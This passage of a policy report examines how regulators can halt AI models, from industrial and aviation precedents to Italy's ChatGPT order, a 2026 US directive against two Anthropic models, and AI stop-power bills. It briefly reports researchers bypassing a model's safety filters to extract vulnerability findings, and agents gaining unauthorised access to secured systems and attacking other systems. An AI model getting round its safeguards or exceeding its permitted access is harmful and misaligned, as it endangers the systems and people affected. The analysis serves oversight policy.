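In other respects the mine law is stricter. The operator has 30 days to challenge a withdrawal order before an independent commission, which must act quickly, but neither the commission nor a court may suspend the order in the meantime. Miners' representatives can also ask the commission to reinstate an order that an inspector lifted too soon. British housing law is much more lenient, since prohibition orders under the *Housing Act 2004* generally take effect only after 28 days and an appeal can delay them further.

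The British rule for prohibition notices seems the best of these for a halted AI model. The order should stay in force during an appeal, but a judge should be able to suspend it within days, because hospitals or security teams may depend on the model and a wrongful halt could hurt them too.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

After a crash, aviation regulators have to decide whether to ground every aircraft of the same model. On 29 October 2018 a nearly new 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Investigators soon suspected a program called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down in response to one faulty sensor. In November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software.

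In an internal analysis that December, the FAA predicted as many as fifteen more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the fault. The agency believed that the new instructions would control the risk until the software was ready. The public learned of the estimate only a year later, at a congressional hearing.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, noting that two newly delivered aircraft had crashed in the same phase of flight. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March. That evening the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said the agency's review had found no systemic performance problems and no basis for a grounding. Canada grounded the aircraft on 13 March, and the FAA did the same a few hours later.

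The FAA still did not know the cause when it issued the emergency order, but it now had better satellite data on the flight path and a piece of wreckage that indicated how the aircraft's controls were set after take-off. Both resembled evidence from the Lion Air crash, and the order cited "the possibility of a shared cause". US law allowed this because the FAA may issue an immediate order whenever its Administrator believes a safety emergency exists. Aircraft already in the air could complete their flights, and airlines could seek permission to fly empty aircraft to storage or repair.

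China grounded the 737 MAX two days before the FAA did, and on weaker evidence. Critics often compare the two, but no 737 MAX crashed during those two days. The far more harmful delay was the four and a half months between the accidents, when the FAA knew about the fault and relied on pilots to handle it. A regulator judging whether a model's safeguards are good enough for now could make the same mistake, particularly if the safeguard depends on people reacting correctly within seconds.

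The emergency order stayed in force until the FAA changed it and set no conditions for returning to service, which was reasonable while nobody knew the cause. The agency worked out the conditions during the halt. Boeing rewrote the program so that it compared two sensors, activated only once in each event and left the pilot enough control to overcome it. FAA pilots flew certification tests in the summer of 2020. In August the agency published its proposed requirements for public comment, and in September US, Canadian, Brazilian and European regulators evaluated the pilot training together.

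The FAA lifted the order on 18 November 2020, twenty months after issuing it. Airlines still had to install the software, reroute some wiring, test the sensors, make a flight without passengers and train their pilots. The FAA had left much of the original certification to Boeing employees, but it now inspected each newly built aircraft itself. US passenger flights resumed on 29 December. The European regulator waited until January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023.

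### The deepwater drilling moratorium

In *Hornbeck v. Salazar*, a US court found that regulators had halted more drilling than their evidence justified. On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers. Oil was still pouring from the well on 28 May, when the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, imposed a six-month moratorium on drilling in water deeper than 500 feet, which stopped work at 33 other wells. Government inspectors had checked most of the rigs at those wells after the accident and found only minor problems.

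Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied vessels to the rigs, sued along with other companies, and on 22 June Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium. He found that the department had not adequately explained why it chose 500 feet, or why it regarded rigs that had passed inspection as dangerous. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" he asked. He also found that the department had given the false impression that a group of outside engineers endorsed the moratorium.

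Nine years later, grounding every 737 MAX was arguably justified, because the aircraft shared a design and a program that investigators already suspected. The drilling rigs had different owners, equipment and crews, and the department had grouped them by water depth. If one developer's model caused a disaster, an AI regulator would also have to decide which other models to halt. It could easily justify halting other copies of that model, and probably later versions trained from it. To halt every developer's models, it would need evidence of a weakness that they share.

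Feldman's decision doesn't prove that drilling was safe. In January 2011 the national commission that investigated the spill concluded that its root causes were systemic and might well recur without major reform. Halting even a well-run rig also made sense because the equipment and crews that could contain a second spill were busy with the first, so another blowout might have gone on for months.

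The department used the argument in a second moratorium on 12 July, which applied to rigs based on their blowout-control equipment instead of water depth. Judicial review had forced the government to give better reasons, but the new order halted most of the same drilling, so the companies gained little from winning in court. Feldman later held the department in contempt for how it responded to his ruling, but an appeals court reversed him because his injunction had not forbidden a new order.

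The second moratorium ended on 12 October, about seven weeks early. Companies still needed new permits under stricter safety rules, and regulators did not issue the first permit for the kind of well that had been halted until 28 February 2011. Some rigs had left the Gulf for work elsewhere. A federal study in September 2010 estimated that the moratorium would temporarily reduce employment on the Gulf Coast by 8,000 to 12,000 jobs. Companies deciding whether to keep their staff needed to know when they could work again, which they could not determine from the moratorium's end date.

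### Shutting down safely and starting again

In July 2013, shutting down a locomotive contributed to a disaster in the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. An engineer had parked a train carrying crude oil on a slope above the town for the night. He left one locomotive running because its engine supplied air to the brakes. The locomotive caught fire, and firefighters put out the flames and shut down the engine, as the railway's instructions required. Nobody started another locomotive, so air slowly leaked from the brakes. About an hour later the train rolled downhill, derailed in the town centre and exploded, killing 47 people.

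The Transportation Safety Board of Canada identified eighteen causes and contributing factors, not just the shutdown. One was that the engineer had set seven handbrakes when the train needed at least seventeen. Turning off a burning engine was an obvious step, but the people at the scene needed to know what else depended on that engine, and the railway had sent an employee who did not know how locomotives worked.

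Under US workplace law, a judge who orders people out of a dangerous plant can let some stay to remove the danger, to keep a continuous process ready to resume, or to shut it down "in a safe and orderly manner". Perez calls this kind of halt a sequenced shutdown, because an abrupt stop in a chemical plant can cause the release that the operators want to prevent. The mine law has similar exceptions and, according to OpenJurist's *30 USC 814*, the people who may enter a closed area include qualified miners' representatives whose presence is necessary for the investigation.

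An order halting Larkfield's model should be just as specific. Suppose the model is an agent that carries out tasks on customers' computers, and it is halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system. Stopping it midway could leave the records unusable. The order could forbid new tasks immediately and give existing ones an hour to reach a safe point, with a person watching. It should allow no delay if the agent is attacking other systems. It should also require Larkfield to keep the logs and an isolated copy of the model, because investigators will need them to explain the fault.

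The laws also differ on who decides that an activity may resume. Under a British prohibition notice, the company may restart without the inspector's approval once it has fixed the problems listed in the notice, but restarting earlier is a crime. In a US mine, the inspector must first determine that both the danger and the conditions that caused it are gone. In 1997, the EPA closed a foam manufacturer called Trinity American after residents suffered chest pain and severe headaches. The company could resume only after the EPA had approved a safety plan for those residents, according to Adashek.

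The regulator, not the developer, should decide when a stopped AI system can restart, as mine inspectors and the FAA do. A company can judge its own repair of a missing guard rail because an inspector who returns can see whether the rail is there. But a developer that has retrained a model may sincerely believe it has removed the fault when it has only made the fault harder to find. The regulator should also accept a partial restart, perhaps without the feature that caused the trouble, so that customers do not have to wait for a complete fix.

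### How likely the harm must be

The right time to stop depends on the cost of the halt as well as the chance of harm. Suppose that withdrawing Larkfield's model would cost the company and its customers $10 million a day, and that the regulator needs fourteen days to investigate an alarming test. A halt during the investigation would cost $140 million. If the danger is real, an attack using the model would cause $7 billion of damage. Let *p* be the chance that the attack happens during those fourteen days if the model stays available, and assume that a halt would prevent it. The halt is worth its cost when

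*p* × $7 billion > $140 million, or *p* > 2 percent.

If officials put the chance of an attack at 5 percent, waiting has an expected cost of $350 million, so they should stop the model. But in nineteen out of twenty such cases there would have been no attack, and the halt would look like a mistake afterwards. A regulator that waits until it is sure will wait too long, so it matters that the British judges did not treat a cancelled notice as a criticism of the inspector. A court that required proof that harm was more likely than not would refuse an order even at a 40 percent chance, when waiting has an expected cost of $2.8 billion.

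The calculation can also show when to lift an order. Suppose that after two weeks of tests, officials put the chance of an attack in the next two weeks at 1 percent. Extending the halt would cost another $140 million and avoid an expected loss of only $70 million, so they should let the model return. An order that expires unless the regulator renews it, like the EPA's, forces officials to review the evidence again.

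The threshold rises if the halt is less effective. If attackers could do half as much damage with another company's model, stopping Larkfield's would prevent only half the loss, and the chance of an attack would have to exceed 4 percent. The threshold also rises if the halt itself causes harm, for instance by taking away a tool that security teams use to find weaknesses before attackers do.

The formula's weak point is the probability estimate. The FAA could base its estimate on a known aircraft, a known fault and flight records, and it still underestimated the danger of waiting. Nobody has comparable records for the worst harms that a frontier model might cause, so two competent experts could reasonably put the probability at 0.1 percent and 10 percent. The formula would also justify halting a model on almost any speculation if the possible harm is large enough. A stop law should therefore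 require specific evidence, such as a test in which the model broke into a realistic network and its safeguards failed to prevent it. A regulator with that evidence should not also have to show that a disaster is likely.

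## Two cases in which authorities took AI models offline: Italy in 2023 and the United States in 2026

Legislatures have given mine inspectors and aviation regulators stop powers specific to their industries. Neither Italy in 2023 nor the United States in 2026 had such a power for AI, so officials used laws written for other purposes to halt models. Italy's data protection authority used privacy law against OpenAI's ChatGPT, and the US Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models.

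### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that the bug might also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' payment cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of the bug from the press and opened an investigation, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). On 30 March, its president issued an urgent order on his own, and the rest of the board ratified it nine days later.

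The legal basis was Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets a national authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. According to Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, the Garante found that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and had no proper legal basis for training on it. It also found that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people and had no age check, although OpenAI's terms excluded children under 13. None of these findings depended on the bug that prompted the investigation.

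The order required OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy as soon as it received the decision, and to report within 20 days on what it had done. A chatbot can't answer a question without processing what the user types, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government. The block did little for Italians whose data OpenAI had already used in training, because the same model remained available in other countries.

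OpenAI's managers met the board by video on 5 April and asked it to lift the order. On 11 April the board set nine conditions, listed in the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April, and the halt would end once it did. It had to publish a notice about its use of personal data, let people object to that use, and let them correct false statements about themselves, or have the data erased if correction was technically impossible. It also had to ask users their age and stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data. The other two conditions, a plan for proper age verification and an information campaign in the Italian media, had later deadlines.

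On 28 April OpenAI wrote that it had met the seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy the same day, ANSA (2023) reported. In about four weeks, the Garante had obtained changes that anyone could check on a website. Some of the changes were weak. OpenAI was still researching how to correct false statements and meanwhile offered a form and an email address, and the age check relied on whatever date of birth a user typed in. None of the nine conditions dealt with the bug.

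At the start of 2025 the authority also restricted the processing of Italian users' data by the two Chinese companies that run the chatbot DeepSeek (Garante, 2026).

### The fine and its annulment

The investigation continued after ChatGPT returned. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for several violations, including failing to notify it of the data breach and training models without first identifying a legal basis. It also ordered a six-month information campaign, because it considered OpenAI had never properly run the one required in 2023. OpenAI had placed notices in two newspapers and arranged an interview with its chief technology officer, but the 2023 order required it to agree the content with the Garante first, and it had not done so.

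The Tribunale di Roma (2026), a first-instance court, suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that OpenAI guaranteed the full sum, and annulled it a year later. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU office normally leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had founded an Irish subsidiary six days before the Italian order, and the Irish authority formally recognised it in February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante had begun proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by then. The judge disagreed, partly because this would require an authority to determine the nature of each violation before it knew whether it had jurisdiction.

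She therefore never examined whether OpenAI had broken the law or whether the findings behind the 2023 halt were correct. Her ruling probably leaves the power to halt a service intact, because she noted that the GDPR lets any national authority take provisional measures in urgent cases.

### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong filters against dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few organisations that used it to defend computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

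The letter prohibited Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reported that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Its older models stayed available.

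Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, although Perez calls the directive unpublished and its legal basis unstated. The letter cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about exports that help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including Russia and China. Yet it covered foreigners of every nationality and named no military-intelligence use.

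It is doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. A foreign customer sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the weights, the numbers that make up the model. According to Harvard Law Review, Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules and has said that potential access to a technology is not the same as releasing it. Commerce might reply that a foreign rival can copy much of a model's ability by collecting enough of its answers. But the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the country exempt compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct its source code.

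Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal theory more plausible. An answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might count as controlled technology. That would justify controlling dangerous answers, but banning all foreign use would require proof that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. Rozenshtein also noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, evidently because its members thought existing law didn't cover it. On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court.

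### The dispute over the evidence

A report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, prompted the directive. The researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's filters and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The letter gave Anthropic no details of the government's concern. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons. He said the bypass made a cyberweapon usable. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks also said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the government issued the directive reluctantly, as a last resort.

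Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) does not mention such a request. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It also said no tester had found a method that unlocked the model's dangerous abilities more generally. Anthropic doubted that any developer could make a model impossible to bypass, and argued that applying the government's standard across the industry would halt nearly every new frontier model.

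After two weeks of testing, Anthropic had a stronger case. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also obtained a demonstration of how to exploit one of them, which the June statement had not mentioned, but every model Anthropic tested could produce that too. If this is right, the halt prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have done the same work with models that stayed on sale. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, after the order. On 12 June officials knew that someone had got past the filters on a model with unusually strong hacking skills, and they may not have known what else the method could get the model to do. That could justify a short halt while experts found out. It is harder to see why officials could not say in the letter what Anthropic should look for.

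### How access returned

Commerce restored access in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that there were now sufficient safeguards for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but restoring it first made sense because only known organisations could use it. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

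By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Persistent attackers will still get past it sometimes, but Anthropic says the answers they get are not detailed enough to help them. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

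According to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic also committed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane notes that the detailed terms remain undisclosed. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but it set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The FAA also worked out its conditions for returning the 737 MAX to service while the plane was grounded, but it published them in draft and let the public comment, whereas Anthropic's customers had no chance to comment.

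On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress, including Jay Obernolte, sent Lutnick twelve questions, set out in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked who had evaluated the model, whether other models had the same capability, whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and what would justify restoring access. No public reply has come to light. The government's technical evidence is also still unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether Sacks or Anthropic described the weakness more accurately.

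### OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI complied under protest, Perez writes, and the general release followed on 9 July. No order required the delay, and the government's influence rested formally on voluntary testing agreements it had been making with developers since 2024.

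OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best models within hours, so it had good reason to take the request seriously. This is an example of the enforcement pyramid, in which a severe power makes a mild request effective. A request is quick for the government and lets a developer release a model gradually instead of withdrawing it from people who already depend on it. But the government needs no legal basis for a request and does not have to publish its reasons, and if the company agrees, a court has little to review. The executive order of June 2026 disclaims mandatory licensing, but Spencer Fane argues that directives backed by criminal penalties make the voluntary system coercive in practice.

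### Where borrowed powers fall short

Both authorities acted faster than most regulators do under laws written for the purpose. Both companies complied at once, so neither case shows what would happen if a developer refused.

Privacy law and export law cover particular kinds of wrong or risk, which only sometimes coincide with the dangers of a frontier model. The Garante can act when a company mishandles personal data, but it could do little about a model that helps people design weapons if the company handles everyone's data lawfully. Commerce can use its export power only when there is a foreign user or destination, so a model that only Americans can use is largely beyond that power, however dangerous it is.

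On paper, the June directive let Americans keep using Fable 5. The model went offline for everyone only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. If developers build nationality checks to prepare for the next directive, a similar order would leave the model available to anyone who passes them, including American criminals. That would be a poor way to contain a weakness in the model's filters.

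Italy's conditions for restoring service were clearer because the GDPR already sets out what a lawful service must do, and the Garante could turn those duties into a list. Export law mostly concerns who will receive a product and how they will use it. It has no standard for deciding when a faulty product is safe enough, so Commerce and Anthropic had to negotiate one in private.

Anthropic said in its statement that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company had an interest in more procedure because its products had just gone offline, but the four House members asked for much the same thing. Rozenshtein likewise concluded that Congress would have to write proper standards if the federal government wanted to switch frontier models on and off.

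Neither of these powers, which were made for other purposes, would have suited the attack on Hugging Face a month later. The urgent problem was to stop the agents, and correcting a privacy notice would not have done that. There were also no foreign customers to cut off.

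## Stop powers in AI laws and bills

Italy and the United States halted AI models under laws written for other purposes, but a few governments have laws that specifically provide for stopping AI. These laws differ in who gives the order, what must happen first and how much whoever gives it has to prove. They also differ in what the order can halt, which might be training, a company's internal use of a model, the model's release, or a service already running.

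### How Perez counted seven laws in forty

Perez found binding requirements on stopping AI in only seven of the forty instruments he surveyed. That result depends partly on how he counted. He included laws and other documents whose main purpose is to govern AI, but left out laws on older activities that now use AI, so Texas's power to suspend the authorisation of driverless vehicles does not appear. He counted provisions that let an authority order the interruption of a system or service, or that require a company to interrupt one or make interruption possible. He did not count provisions for cutting off a single user.

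The seven are the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's AI law, two Korean acts, two sets of Chinese rules and California's AI Transparency Act. The Californian law is a borderline case. If a licensee alters a generative AI system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-made, the company that supplied it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The licensee must then stop using the system, but everyone else can keep using it.

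Counting all forty instruments makes stop powers look rarer than they are. Thirteen are state laws on companion chatbots that address much the same problem, and nine are technical standards or sets of company commitments, most of them voluntary. If the chatbot laws were counted as one, seven of 28 instruments would include stop powers.

Of the seven, only the AI Act, the Vietnamese law and the older Korean act provide for stopping a system while it runs, and the AI Act leaves that to private parties. The others mostly suspend a service or end one company's use of a system. The only binding provision Perez found that applies to a general-purpose model itself is in the AI Act.

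### The European power to withdraw a model

Article 93(1)(c) of the AI Act allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it. A restriction could limit the model to certain customers. Withdrawal ends its supply, and recall applies to what customers already have. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, not for models. However, its definition of recall includes "disabling the use" of a system, and the Commission could argue that the same applies to a model. If customers can reach the model only through the provider's servers, withdrawal and recall have the same effect.

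The European Commission must evaluate a model before it can request mitigation, but it may request withdrawal whenever that is "necessary and appropriate". On the wording alone, it needs less evidence to request withdrawal, even though that is the harshest measure. The EU's general principle of proportionality probably removes much of this difference, because a court would ask why a milder measure would not do. The loose wording could still be valuable in an emergency, because officials with strong evidence from a whistleblower or another government would not have to finish their own evaluation first, or wait for the provider to disobey a milder request.

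The power applies only to the market, so the Commission can't use it to halt a training run or stop a provider from using the model internally. A provider can challenge the request in the EU's courts, but a lawsuit does not suspend a Commission decision unless a judge orders a suspension. Article 93 sets no conditions for the model's return to the market, so the Commission would have to write them into the request.

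Companies that signed the EU's code of practice have also promised to withhold or withdraw a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable. Each company decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable.

National authorities have separate powers over AI systems. When a system presents a risk, they must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days, and must act themselves if the company doesn't. Article 14 will also require systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have a "stop" button or something similar. The person overseeing the system may press it, but Perez notes that no public authority can order anyone to press it.

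### Vietnam, Korea and China

Vietnam's AI law has been in force since March 2026, and Perez thinks it assigns responsibility for stopping AI more completely than any other national law he examined. Under Article 12, developers and providers must respond to a serious incident by fixing, suspending or recalling the system and telling the authorities. State agencies can also require suspension, recall or reassessment when necessary, even if the company has done everything right.

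In Vietnam, an agency can use this power only after a serious incident. For systems already running when the law took effect, however, Article 35 lets the authority demand suspension or termination if it determines that they risk causing serious harm. The Article 35 power is transitional, ending in March 2027 for most systems and in September 2027 for those in healthcare, education and finance. The legislature would do better to make it permanent and extend it to new systems, which officials know least about.

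Korea's emergency shutdown provision dates from 2020. Under Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may request a shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. This trigger suits physical dangers because officials don't have to prove that the company broke a rule, but it would not cover an AI agent wiping a bank's records.

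The provision has weaknesses that might matter more in practice. The science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so a company might argue that lacking one is good cause for not using it. No agency has the lead, and Perez doubts that a power spread across the whole central government could handle a real emergency. A newer Korean law only funds research into how the shutdown might work.

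China's powers are mainly about controlling information. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI, regulators can suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious. Rules on human-like chatbots, in force since July 2026, also let them suspend new registrations, or stop the whole service if the provider refuses to make corrections. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit the chatbot's functions or shut it down, and keep the records. Perez found no other law in force that specifies what a company must preserve when it stops a system. These powers apply to services offered to the public, but the provisions do not cover stopping the models behind them.

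### Shutdown powers in American bills

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in 2024. A bill called S.B. 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down training, the model itself and every modified version they controlled. Developers would also have had to set out in advance when they would do so and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings.

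The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users, suspend a suspicious pattern of use and shut the system down. These duties would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company sells access to them and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Perez describes the bill as the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation. Supporters say no existing law guarantees that developers can shut their systems down, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

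The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then verify. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and a request left unanswered would count as refused. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of its issue.

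The trigger in this bill needs more work. One kind of covered incident is unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. Other kinds require no harm, including a system's pursuit of any goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended. A coding agent that ignored its instructions and reorganised someone's files might qualify, though the Secretary's response would have to be proportionate. Yet if a test showed that a model can design a biological weapon, the Secretary could not act until an incident had occurred, and incidents during structured testing don't count. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", which is broader than the power in the bill's text.

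The order also has no expiry date and sets no conditions for the model's return. A developer that repaired its model six months later would have missed both deadlines for challenging the order and would depend on the Secretary choosing to lift it.

Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bill in July with a Republican co-sponsor, and it is now before the House Homeland Security Committee. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), he wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. If it hasn't become law by then, it will lapse, and he would have to introduce it again in the next Congress. His election in November as chair of the House Democrats will give him more influence there.

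### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act's stop power is more carefully designed. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the training, internal use or release of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could then act before a model reached any customers, which neither Article 93 nor the AI Kill Switch Act would allow.

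The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. It would take effect when the developer received it and last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing within the department, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of that request. At the hearing, the government would have to show the developer all the information it relied on and prove that "adequate evidence" supports the order.

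A final order would require a written finding with reasons. It would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding on the facts at that time. The Secretary would have to lift an order once the developer had met the conditions stated in it or the danger had passed, and would have 14 days to answer a developer's application to lift it. No other bill or law in this comparison has such thorough rules for ending an order.

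The bill sets a high threshold for the amount of harm but a much lower one for its likelihood. The danger has to be "present or impending", but catastrophic risk means only a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to a disaster, so the Secretary could plausibly argue that a 5 percent chance of an attack next week is enough. The low threshold for likelihood is sensible for a temporary halt, but it gives the Secretary a good deal of discretion, which makes the quality of the review more important.

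Private assessors would supply some of the evidence. They would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk they find to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

Federal officials, including the President, could not use any other means to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk. This would make it harder to repeat the June 2026 directive, though an official could still claim another reason, such as keeping a technology away from a foreign army.

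By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but it had not left committee. Trahan published a summary of her revised version on 19 November but had not published the full text a week later.

### Anthropic's draft, the Senate talks and the Sanders-Casar bill

Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the government could block a model's release or use only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would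 have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

Baker Botts adds that no incident disclosed so far has caused that much damage. The power might still have been useful, since the threshold concerns what might happen, but Commerce would have to persuade the judge that an unprecedented harm was close. As of early November, the draft was private and no member had introduced it.

Senate negotiators have discussed a duty of care that would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September that the Commerce Secretary might get the power to demand proof that developers were taking those steps. That power alone would not let the Secretary halt a model, but it could make a later halt much easier to justify, because a developer's failure to show how it controlled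 a danger would be evidence against it. The senators were still debating the proposal at the time.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to impose the halt itself. They introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in both houses in September. According to Crowell & Moring, it would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. No official would have to find that a particular model was dangerous, so the government could not lose a dispute about the evidence. But because the pause would depend on Congress creating an agency, it could end before anyone had solved a technical problem, or continue for years because Congress could not agree on a budget.

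The definition of superintelligence could also be hard to apply. Its criteria include the ability to speed up AI research and to gain unauthorised access to secured systems, which OpenAI's agents had already done in July. The ban would cover existing models if meeting one criterion were enough. If a model had to meet all of them, developers would keep disputing whether it met the last one. Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, is planning another bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. With a Republican president and a Democratic Congress, neither bill would easily become law.

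| Law or bill | Who orders the halt | Trigger and proof | What it can halt | Review | Return conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93(1)(c), in force | European Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | A model's availability on the market | EU courts, which can suspend the request | None stated |
| Vietnam, Article 12, in force | State agencies | A serious incident, and a need to act | A system, running or on the market | General administrative law | None stated |
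| Korea, Article 60, in force | Head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | A running system or service | Company may refuse for good cause | None stated |
| China, 2023 and 2026 rules, in force | Several departments | Mainly refusal to correct a violation | A service to the public | General administrative law | None stated |
| AI Kill Switch Act, in committee | Homeland Security Secretary | Secretary determines that an incident has occurred | A running service | Secretary, then a federal appeals court | None stated |
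| FRONTIER Act, in committee | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk; preliminary view, then a written finding | Training, internal use or release | Department hearing, then a court after the final order | Secretary must state them in the order |
| Anthropic's draft, not introduced | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable, near-term risk above the damage or casualty threshold | Release or use | Judge decides before the halt | Not public |
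| Sanders-Casar bill, introduced | Congress, by statute | None for individual models | Advanced development; release of superintelligence | Challenge to the statute | A new federal safety agency |

### Licensing

Under almost all of these laws and bills, a developer may go ahead until somebody stops it. Under a licensing system, the developer must first get permission, which the regulator can refuse, attach conditions to or later revoke. Licensing therefore keeps a model off the market when nobody knows whether it is safe, whereas a stop power leaves it on sale.

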